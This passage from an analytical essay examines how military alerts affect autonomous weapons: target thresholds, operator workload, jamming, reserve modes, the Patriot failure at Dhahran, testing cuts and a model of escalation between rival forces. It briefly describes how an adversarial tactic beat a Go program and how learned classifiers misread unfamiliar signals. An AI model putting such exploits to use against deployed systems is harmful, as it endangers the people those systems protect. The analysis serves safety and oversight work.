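Widening the target classes makes identification harder, because few harmless objects fly like a ballistic missile but many look like a military truck. Lowering the confidence threshold, the score an object must reach before the weapon may attack it, further increases the risk of attacking a harmless object.

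Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road and 50 of them are military. At a strict threshold, the software selects 90% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian ones, or 45 military and 19 civilian trucks. At a looser threshold, it selects 98% and 8%, or 49 military and 76 civilian trucks. Loosening the threshold selects four more military trucks and puts 57 more civilian trucks at risk. If 950 of the trucks were military, the same change would select 76 more military trucks and put only three more civilian trucks at risk.

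A lower threshold can therefore be sensible on a battlefield that civilians have left but disastrous fifty miles behind it. An alert is dangerous because one order sets the same threshold for both places. Engineers also choose thresholds from test data, but a crisis changes what the sensors detect, as army trucks leave their barracks and mix with civilian traffic while the enemy puts out decoys.

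### When the operator falls behind

The switch from approval mode to veto mode matters most when an operator is busy. Suppose the software sends one operator tracks, meaning objects it proposes to attack, and he can review four a minute on average. Assume that:

- tracks arrive at random around a steady average;
- review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
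- he takes the tracks in order and reviews every one, even if the weapon has already attacked it.

If *a* tracks arrive each minute, the share that take longer than *t* minutes to clear, including both waiting and review, is e^(−(4 − a)t). The operator's spare capacity is 4 − *a*, which falls from three tracks a minute to one as arrivals rise from one a minute to three.

| Tracks arriving per minute | Average time to clear | Share taking over 30 seconds | Number taking over 30 seconds, per hour |
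|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 22% | 13 |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 61% | 109 |

If a review runs late, the track waits in approval mode, but in a veto mode with a 30-second countdown the weapon attacks it before the operator has finished. Tripling the number of tracks produces about eight times as many attacks without a completed review, even though the operator can in principle keep up. At four or more tracks a minute he could not keep up, and in approval mode the backlog would grow without limit.

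As with weapons free, whether approval mode or veto mode is better depends on the share of tracks that are real attackers. Suppose three tracks arrive each minute. If one in ten is an attacker, approval mode leaves about 11 attackers an hour unanswered for at least 30 seconds, while veto mode attacks about 98 harmless objects an hour. If nine in ten are attackers, approval mode leaves about 98 attackers an hour unanswered for that long, while veto mode attacks about 11 harmless objects.

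These results depend heavily on the assumption that the operator reviews every track. If the software instead removes a track from his queue once the weapon attacks it, he stops spending time on decisions that no longer matter. At three tracks a minute, the share attacked without a completed review then falls from 61% to 28%, but at one track a minute it falls only from 22% to 18%. With the original queue, dividing the three tracks a minute evenly between two operators lowers the share to 29%. Lengthening the countdown to 90 seconds lowers it to 22%, if the threat allows that much time. Even an operator with nothing else to do would miss the 30-second deadline for about 14% of tracks, because some reviews are slow.

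Real crises would probably be worse than the model in one respect, because attacks and false alarms come in bursts. A real operator might also hurry, missing fewer deadlines but making more mistakes. In approval mode, he might start approving whatever the software proposes, which would make the system work almost as it does in veto mode without anyone changing the setting.

The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of the tempo. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of these targets before the war, and more than one person would have reviewed them, so no single operator would have had to review a target every 86 seconds. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon, in its revised targeting doctrine,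 expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

### When the link fails

A weapon that loses contact with its operator can stop, return, finish the attack it has begun, or look for new targets. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but has no separate rule for how the weapon should respond. The weapon's designers decide that, within the general limits on time and area.

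In the war in Ukraine, jamming has cut the radio link to many small attack drones, often in the last stretch of flight, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. So by 2025 both sides were using software that keeps a drone on course to its target after the link is lost. Typically the pilot chooses the target and locks the drone onto it, and the drone flies the final approach itself.

The pilot therefore hands over less of the decision to the machine than the term "killer robot" suggests. He still selects the target, so such a drone would be semi-autonomous under the American definitions, but he can no longer break off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the "tank" turns out to be a tractor. Manufacturers and officials have also described drones that find their own targets, but it is hard to tell from public evidence how often anyone has used them this way.

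Armies can counter jamming without handing more decisions to machines. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot keeps control to the end, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Ukraine is good evidence that wartime pressure leads militaries to let drones continue without a radio link, because both sides lost drones when they relied on one. It is weaker evidence about alerts, because engineers and soldiers made these changes over years of fighting and could see what went wrong after each one. A peacetime force that switched every drone to "continue without a link" on the first day of a crisis would not have that experience.

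### Shared tracks and fast updates

Sharing target data lets a weapon fire at something its own sensors have not detected. This can save a ship or a base, since a distant radar may detect an incoming missile first. But a single mistaken report can also set off several weapons, and the units that receive it no longer check it with their own sensors.

The 2023 directive already weakened one such buffer. Under the 2012 version, a supervised autonomous weapon was exempt from special approval only if people were located with it. Scharre explains that this was so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version allows weapons with nobody beside them to be used for networked defence. The operator's ability to stop such a weapon then depends on the network, which may itself have failed.

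A shared record can also be wrong for a long time before anyone uses it. According to NOTUS, early in the war with Iran American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Bloomberg reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children and that the school was beside a naval base in Minab. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon was involved. The strike shows that having people involved does not correct a bad record if they rely on it, and a network of autonomous weapons could pass the same record to many units in seconds.

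Fast software updates are useful in a crisis because an enemy will change its radar signals, decoys and jamming. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires tests after each change to check that safety features still work. In a crisis, the need for speed conflicts with the need for testing, because the weapons run the old software until the tests are finished.

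A short trial may not catch a rare fault. Suppose an update causes one mistaken attack per 1,000 hours of operation. Ten weapons running it for a day accumulate 240 hours, so there is about a 21% chance that the fault appears. If the update were then installed on 1,000 weapons, they would make about one mistaken attack an hour.

American rules on updates became stricter in some ways and looser in others in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, new guidance treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Later that month Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones. Under the memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and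 officials should give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

The memo did not change the rules for using these defences in operations, and Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Skipping a repeated review is reasonable if the first one was good. But skipping it removes a buffer if the second service would have used the system in different surroundings and nobody recognised that the difference mattered.

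### What American policy permits

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are among the three at both stages. The requirement includes weapons with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. Scharre cites Aegis and Patriot as examples of weapons whose modes differ in autonomy.

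The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. These weapons may attack only objects, such as missiles and aircraft, and not people. A second exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and Scharre points out that it is not limited to local defence against fast or mass attacks. A force could therefore use veto mode for much of its own protection without senior review, in peacetime or in a crisis.

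Such a weapon must let its operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the example above, one operator with three tracks a minute and a 30-second countdown would often not have time to use the stop button. Whether the weapon still counts as supervised depends on the operator's workload as well as the weapon's design, and an alert changes the workload.

A commander in a crisis cannot lawfully turn every semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Under the directive, the heads of the combatant commands, who run American operations, may not use or modify weapons in ways that require senior review unless senior officials have approved it. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings come to differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. But if they have already approved its autonomous mode, the directive does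 not require them to approve each switch into it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed this power in March, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls it a significant loophole. A waiver does not remove the separate duty to test the weapon. But the reviewers confirm before fielding that the tests were adequate, so a waiver removes an independent check on the testing.

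It is unclear how much the review has constrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. This makes a permanent, secret waiver harder, but it would do little during a short crisis, which could end before the report was due. In October 1962, only six days passed between Kennedy's televised speech and the Soviet announcement that the missiles would leave Cuba.

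The overdue revision of the directive may change these rules. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the 2023 text does not require this.

The Senate's draft defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A committee had approved it by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the next one because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he still thought Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law. His trust seems reasonable for ordinary purchases, but a commander who expects an attack tomorrow may accept an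 unreliable weapon if the alternative is having no weapon.

### Could machines keep their limits better than tired crews?

There is a good case that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistaken attacks than human crews. A program does not get tired, and one that blocked firing without approval would have spared Flight 752. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may well do better than people under normal operating conditions. The research organisation CNA (2018) argued that international talks should focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on whether a human controls each step. By that standard, a machine that makes fewer mistaken attacks than a crew is an improvement, even in veto mode.

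This would hold in a crisis only if the limits were built into the weapon itself and the alert left them unchanged. A program keeps to whatever boundary it is given, even if nervous commanders at headquarters tripled it an hour earlier. If an alert both exhausts the crews and loosens the software's settings, the fair comparison is between a tired crew and a machine with crisis settings, not peacetime ones.

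The weapon would also need accurate information about where it is and what its sensors are pointed at. The missile unit near Tehran had its directions wrong by more than 100 degrees. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could attack a target outside its permitted zone after calculating that the target was inside it. False satellite navigation signals could have a similar effect on many weapons at once.

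The hardest condition to check is that the crisis resembles the tests. Suppose a tired crew wrongly attacks 1 harmless object in 100. A machine wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 in situations like those in its tests, but 1 in 20 in unfamiliar ones. The machine is safer overall as long as fewer than about 18% of the situations are unfamiliar. Whether someone favours the machine or the crew may therefore depend on how much they expect jamming, decoys and fleeing civilians to make a crisis differ from an exercise.

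The number of possible combinations of settings makes familiarity harder to achieve. If each of the eight settings has just one peacetime and one crisis position, there are 256 combinations. The directive provides for extra tests of each new operating state, as determined by the Pentagon's testing office, but testing all 256 thoroughly would take a great deal of work. A force that allowed only three or four combinations would be less flexible but much easier to test.

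Monitoring weapons in use could show how often they encounter situations their tests didn't cover. The directive requires plans for this, but monitoring seems uneven in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The office responsible for teaching the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

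## What happens when wartime modes have never been exercised?

Armed forces deliberately avoid using some of their crisis settings in peacetime. American doctrine calls these settings wartime reserve modes. *JP 3-85*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, describes them as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, radios, navigation aids, weapons and similar equipment. They help in war if the enemy doesn't know about them or misunderstands them, but the enemy could exploit or neutralise them if it knew in advance. An older Joint Chiefs manual, *JP 3-13.1*, says they are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted" before a war or emergency.

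### Why forces keep modes in reserve

Armed forces record each other's signals in peacetime to build catalogues of radars and radios, with their locations, frequencies and pulse patterns. Once a radar is in the catalogue, an enemy can program aircraft to recognise it, jammers to drown it out and missiles to home in on it. If a radar has never transmitted a waveform where anyone could hear it, the catalogue has no entry for it.

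Suppose a jammer has 1,000 watts of power and the enemy has heard a radar use four channels. He can put 250 watts on each. If the radar can use any of 40 channels in war, he has only 25 watts for each, unless he can find the right channel quickly and concentrate his power there. (These figures are invented.)

A radar's new channels start to lose their advantage as soon as it uses them, because the enemy records the signals and reprograms his equipment. Commanders therefore have good reason to save reserve modes for the first days of a war and then switch many systems at once. As a result, the first full test of how these modes work together may take place in combat. *JP 3-85* warns that problems of safety, reliability and interoperability become more likely when equipment operates in electromagnetic conditions it was not designed and tested for.

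Wartime modes can go unexercised in three ways. A secret mode may have worked in tests by itself but never been tested alongside other systems. An ordinary mode may run for longer, or on a larger scale, than it does in peacetime. A learned system, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules, may meet enemy behaviour that its examples did not include.

### A secret mode tested alone

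Suppose ten systems operate near each other, each with one peacetime mode and one reserve mode. They form 45 pairs, and each pair can be in four combinations of modes, for 180 in total. Ordinary exercises cover the 45 combinations in which both systems are in their peacetime modes. The other 135 involve at least one reserve mode, and testing each reserve mode with no other system operating nearby covers none of them.

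If every unit switched to wartime modes at the same moment, only 45 of those untested combinations would occur. But neighbouring commands can be at different alert levels, as they were in October 1962, so some systems may still be in peacetime modes after others have switched.

One likely problem is that a force will jam its own equipment. American staffs keep a list of frequencies that their own jammers must avoid. If very few people know about a reserve mode, its frequencies may be missing from the list, or the jammer's crew may not have the latest version. According to the older manual, even good planning can't always prevent a force's electronic warfare from degrading its own equipment.

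Crews may also be unfamiliar with the mode. Sailors on an aircraft carrier constantly practise changes of tempo, whereas a radar operator may have seen a reserve mode only in a classroom. If his screen changes, he has to work out whether the new mode, a fault or the enemy caused it.

Public cases of a reserve mode failing in any of these ways are hard to find. Secrecy or careful engineering could explain their scarcity. For now, this danger is an inference from how the equipment works.

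### Dhahran: an ordinary mode run for too long

The evidence is much better for ordinary modes. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot interceptors were fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) traced the failure to the way the Patriot battery's computer handled time.

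Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, at speeds of up to about 1,500 miles per hour. It would operate for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf it mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes what went wrong:

1. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on.
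2. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to convert this whole number into seconds.
3. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short.
4. The loss was only about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, but 100 hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the error grew to 0.3433 seconds.

A wristwatch with this fault would lose about one second every twelve days, but in Patriot the fault disrupted target tracking. After the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The clock error moved the range gate away from the missile.

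| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At 3,750 miles per hour, a missile travels about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a speed closer to 4,500 miles per hour. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, because Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached about 137 metres, after some 20 hours of operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

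The fault had stayed hidden because batteries had run for shorter periods. If a battery in Europe restarted its computer every four hours, when it moved, and tracked an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour, the shift would never exceed about 11 metres. At Dhahran the battery ran 25 times as long against a target 2.5 times as fast, so the shift was more than 60 times as large. Regular restarts had kept the shift small, although nobody had designed them for that purpose, and continuous readiness removed this protection.

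The correction was nearly in time:

- On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours.
- On 16 February it released corrected software.
- On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long was too long.
- On 24 February a tape with the new software reached Saudi Arabia, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).
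- On 26 February, the day after the attack, the software reached Dhahran.

The engineers therefore needed five days to correct the fault, and delivery took ten. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Installing new software also meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, which a crew expecting missiles would have been reluctant to do.

But the crew could have protected themselves without new software by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The shift grew in proportion to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20 hours, at which point the system would fail. Nobody in the project office used the Israeli data to work this out, because officials assumed no crew would run a battery for that long. An order to restart every eight hours would probably have fixed the problem,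 although a battery with an accurate clock might still have missed the Scud.

American commanders could have found the fault themselves with their portable data recorders, but they decided not to use them because they feared one would shut a battery down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used theirs and passed the data on. The American decision was understandable for any single night, but it left the Army dependent on Israel to learn how its own weapon behaved in war.

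### When the enemy's behaviour is new

A machine-learning system faces a related problem, except that an enemy may create the unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Suppose engineers train software to identify radars from thousands of recorded signals. The recordings will not include the enemy's reserve modes, which the enemy has kept off the air so that no one could record them. Even if the software scores 99% on test signals held back from the same collection, the engineers will know very little about how it will handle the reserve modes.

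Older equipment that compares signals with a stored list can report no match. A learned classifier may assign an unfamiliar signal to the closest category from its training, sometimes with high confidence, unless its designers have trained it to label such signals "unknown". Requiring higher confidence before an attack would then provide less protection than commanders expect.

In a well-known example from the game of Go, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games in 2023. The program had learned by playing against itself and was stronger than any human in normal play. Pelrine used a tactic that another computer program had discovered. He slowly encircled one of the leading program's own encircling groups of stones, and the program failed to detect it. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist this tactic, but newly trained opposing programs could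 still beat them.

Finding such a weakness could be harder in a weapon than in a Go program. The researchers could play the Go program as often as they liked, while an enemy without the weapon's software may get only a few chances to study its reactions, so secrecy gives real protection. But finding one could also be easier, because war lacks Go's fixed rules and complete view of the board, and even with those the Go program had a serious weakness that its makers missed.

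Engineers can partly imitate a reserve mode by leaving one known type of radar out of the training data, checking whether the system flags it as unfamiliar, and repeating this for each type. This tests how the software reacts to novelty in general, and could expose a classifier that never labels a signal "unknown". The test can't show what the software will do with a signal that an enemy has designed to look like something else.

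A force could also misidentify its own reserve modes. If the modes are so secret that the engineers who train its classifiers never receive samples, the classifiers could label a friendly radar unknown or even hostile on the first day of a war. No such case is publicly known. A separate identification signal might prevent the mistake, but these signals can fail, as one did in the 2003 Tornado shootdown.

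### Is a test worth the risk of exposure?

Suppose an unexercised mode has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a realistic exercise would find and fix two-thirds of such faults. The exercise then raises the chance that the mode works from 70% to 90%, provided the enemy doesn't record it. If being recorded makes the mode useless, the exercise is worthwhile as long as the chance of that happening is below about 22%, since 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7.

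For a simple change, such as a new frequency on a well-understood radio, the chance of a fault might be only 3%. By the same calculation, the exercise is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. It therefore makes sense to keep simple modes secret and to accept a higher risk of exposure when testing complicated ones.

The calculation also treats a faulty mode and an exposed one as equally bad, which probably favours secrecy too much. If the enemy has learned about a mode, the force can fall back on its familiar peacetime settings. But a fault that appears during a battle could blind several units or lead them to fire on each other before anyone understands what is happening.

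Testing wartime modes on closed ranges reduces the chance of exposing them. Engineers can test a radar in a shielded chamber, or at a remote site when no foreign satellite or ship is likely to pick up its signals. This works well for one or two systems, but it is much harder to hide an exercise with dozens of ships, aircraft and batteries, which is the kind most likely to reveal how their modes interact.

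Simulation is the safest way to try many combinations because it transmits nothing, but it includes only the conditions someone thought to include. A simulation that ran the real Patriot software for 100 simulated hours would easily have revealed the fault at Dhahran, but one that began every engagement with a freshly started clock never would have, however many Scuds it simulated. Simulations are more useful when engineers compare them with recordings from real operations, and these recordings are easiest to make in ordinary modes.

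Sharing a reserve mode with allies means there are more people who could reveal it. But allies operate the same equipment in different ways, and Dhahran shows how valuable that can be. Allies who will fight side by side also need to know enough to avoid jamming or shooting at each other. A government could give an ally the frequencies to avoid, or a sealed software file for use in war, without explaining how the mode works. With the sealed file, the ally would have to trust software its own engineers had never tested.

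None of these trade-offs excuses a failure to test endurance. Secrecy is a good reason to hide a waveform, but leaving a missile battery switched on for a week to check that its computer keeps working reveals almost nothing to an enemy. The Army did run an endurance test on Patriot after the war. Forces can also practise many changes of scale in the open, such as running a network with ten times the usual number of messages.

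### Cuts to independent testing in the United States

Whoever runs these tests may want the weapon to pass. Partly for this reason, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services still run most of the tests, but the office checks whether they are realistic and gives the defense secretary and Congress a separate opinion.

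In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which also cites GAO, gives the starting figure as 126.

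The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the fall was harmless, because some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster purchasing route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

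Two of the losses directly affect oversight of wartime modes. Staff told GAO that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, the field that includes most reserve modes. Warren's letter, quoting GAO, adds that the reorganisation made classified work harder to oversee because staff had less access to secure rooms. Secret modes already have few outside reviewers, so when one loses access, oversight weakens more than it would for an ordinary program. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs.

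GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a case in which this had already happened, and it acknowledged in its summary that the changes had streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might reduce the quality of second opinions but might not reduce safety.

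Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." What happened at Dhahran partly supports his argument, since soldiers died while a finished correction was in transit. But faster delivery helps only after someone has found the fault, and in 1991 that depended on people recording how the system behaved and examining the results.

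The public can now see less of those results. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted public access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied in their letter that the law requires a version of the reports that is unclassified and needs no safeguarding, and asked for public access to be restored.

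The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for weaknesses that still exist, and it resembles the argument for reserve modes. The concern is much weaker for the old reports, because foreign governments have had years to copy them and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put an archive online. The Patriot case suggests a better compromise, which is to publish the details once the weakness is fixed. GAO published a detailed account of the clock fault, including the table of errors, less than a year after the attack. The Army had already corrected the software, so an enemy could gain little from the account, but designers of systems that might have to run for days could learn from it.

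## Can two alerted forces drive each other upward?

When a force goes on alert, its rival usually notices. Bombers move to other airfields, ships leave port, and radars may transmit signals that nobody has recorded before. If the rival goes on alert in response, the first side sees that too. Bracken's second claim was that warning and intelligence systems had joined American and Soviet strategic forces in this way into "a single gigantic nuclear system", because each side detected the other's moves almost immediately and had to guard against them even when their meaning was unclear. Each side could also monitor the other's warning system, so the two systems might interact in ways that neither government had planned.

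Rival forces are coupled, even without shared wiring or a common commander, because they watch each other and because precautions against an attack look much like preparations for one. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, a chapter from the late 1980s, the political scientist Hermann gave the examples of moving troops forward, sending bombers to their holding points and tightening communications security. A government has good reason to do all three whether it fears an attack or is planning one.

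### 1914, 1956 and 1978

In 1914 an exchange of alerts ended in war. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later. Bracken compares that summer's alerts to ratchets. He thinks the armies' plans, written years earlier, left each government with a choice between striking first and striking second. Many historians put more weight on deliberate decisions in Berlin and Vienna. If they are right, the mobilisations mainly shortened the time for diplomacy. Either way, even a slow exchange can get out of control, as it did in 1914, when armies moved by train and took days to assemble.

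The false reports of November 1956 are weaker evidence of mutual escalation. The Turkish air force went on alert after radar operators mistook swans for jets, and Soviet forces could have seen that alert. But nothing in Bracken's account indicates that Moscow reacted to it, so the night shows only how one side can build up a false picture of the other.

Bracken gives an example from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. SAC then raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, partly to let Moscow know that the submarines had been noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected the alert and dispersal, and the submarines soon returned to their usual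 patrol areas.

In this case the second reaction reversed the first move. Bracken suggests this was possible because little else was happening. Soviet observers could see that only the bombers were active and that American submarines in port were not. In a crisis, with many units moving at once, the dispersal might have looked like preparation for a strike. However, Bracken qualifies his account with the word "apparently", and the Soviet submarines may have been about to leave anyway.

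### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about how much it frightened Moscow. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, describes that year's war scare as a "dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation". On this view, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, and they might have struck first.

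The historian Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly triggered the fear, was far from operational at the time, and the Warsaw Pact observed the exercise calmly. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), Miles describes the exercise's fictional background, in which a war starts in Yemen and spreads until Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway have fallen. None of this had happened, which would have reassured anyone who knew the script, but not someone who saw only coded messages.

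The public record is so thin that even the dates have needed correcting. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, used a declassified Air Force report to show that a then-recent article had given the wrong dates.

An American intelligence review from 1990, declassified in 2015, supports part of the alarmed view. It reported that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone to higher readiness. It also credited American officers in Europe, notably Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, with not raising their own alert in response, though it described their decision as instinctive. This is compatible with much of what Miles found, since a few air units can prepare for an attack that the leadership in Moscow does not expect. If the review is right, the exchange stopped because an officer chose not to respond, which no procedure required.

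### Where reactions died out

| Case | First move | Reaction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1914 | One army mobilises | Its rivals mobilise | Further mobilisations, then war |
| November 1956 | Soviet exercise and escort flight, plus false reports | Turkish alert, concern at the White House | No known Soviet response |
| October 1973 | American DEFCON 3 | No matching Soviet alert | The crisis eased |
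| April 1978 | Soviet submarines approach the American coast | SAC raises alert and disperses bombers | The submarines withdraw |
| November 1983 | NATO exercise | Some Soviet air units raise readiness, according to the 1990 review | No American alert in reply |

Only the 1914 exchange kept escalating. Hermann wrote that the two superpowers had never driven each other's strategic alerts upward in a crisis. The United States had raised the alert level of its strategic forces worldwide three times, while the Soviet Union seemed to have alerted only selected units. He doubted that this would last, because by the late 1980s the Soviet arsenal roughly matched the American one and Moscow might no longer let an American alert go unanswered.

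Soviet procedure also gave commanders reasons to wait. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the Soviet launch system could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. After sending it, the leadership would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack, so they felt less pressure to fire early.

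Soviet officers also distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, software misread sunlight as several American missiles. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite centre, judged it false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because the system was new. Podvig thinks that others would probably have reached the same conclusion without him, and that the most serious step likely to follow was the preliminary command.

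This restraint depended partly on the absence of a severe crisis. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long period of rising tension, so they could dismiss an alarm that came in calmer times. During a mutual alert, they would not have had that reason to doubt an alarm.

### A simple model of the exchange

A little arithmetic shows why some exchanges settle and others don't. Suppose side A raises its alert by 1 unit, perhaps because of a false alarm. B adds a share *b* of A's alert to its own, and A adds a share *a* of B's alert. If both shares are 0.8, B goes up by 0.8, and A responds by adding 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which takes it to 1.64. B responds to that increase, and after the second round A is at about 2.05. Each addition is 64% of the previous one, so the total is:

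A's alert = 1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab)

A settles near 2.8 and B near 2.2. The original false alarm accounts for just over a third of A's final alert, and the rest is A's response to B's responses to A. If *ab* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink, and the alert rises until somebody stops it, both forces reach their highest level, or war begins.

| A's share (*a*) | B's share (*b*) | *ab* | A settles at |
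|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | Does not settle |

Stability depends only on the product of the two shares, so a calm government can make up for a nervous one. Small changes in the shares have a much larger effect as the product approaches 1. Raising both shares from 0.8 to 0.9 nearly doubles the level at which A settles.

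The product also determines whether correcting the original mistake stops the escalation. Suppose A discovers after the first round that its alarm was false and withdraws the initial 1 unit. With *ab* at 0.64, the remaining reaction falls below 0.1 within five more rounds, but with *ab* at 1.2 it keeps growing. If forces behave like Bracken's ratchets, which go up easily but don't come down, even a stable exchange leaves both sides on higher alert than before.

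The model is crude, because real alerts involve many separate measures and come in steps. A government may ignore a small move and respond strongly to a large one, which would fit both the mild outcome of 1978 and Bracken's fear of a threshold beyond which everything changes. A share can also be negative. If the Soviet submarines withdrew because American bombers had dispersed, an increase in one side's alert level led the other to lower its own.

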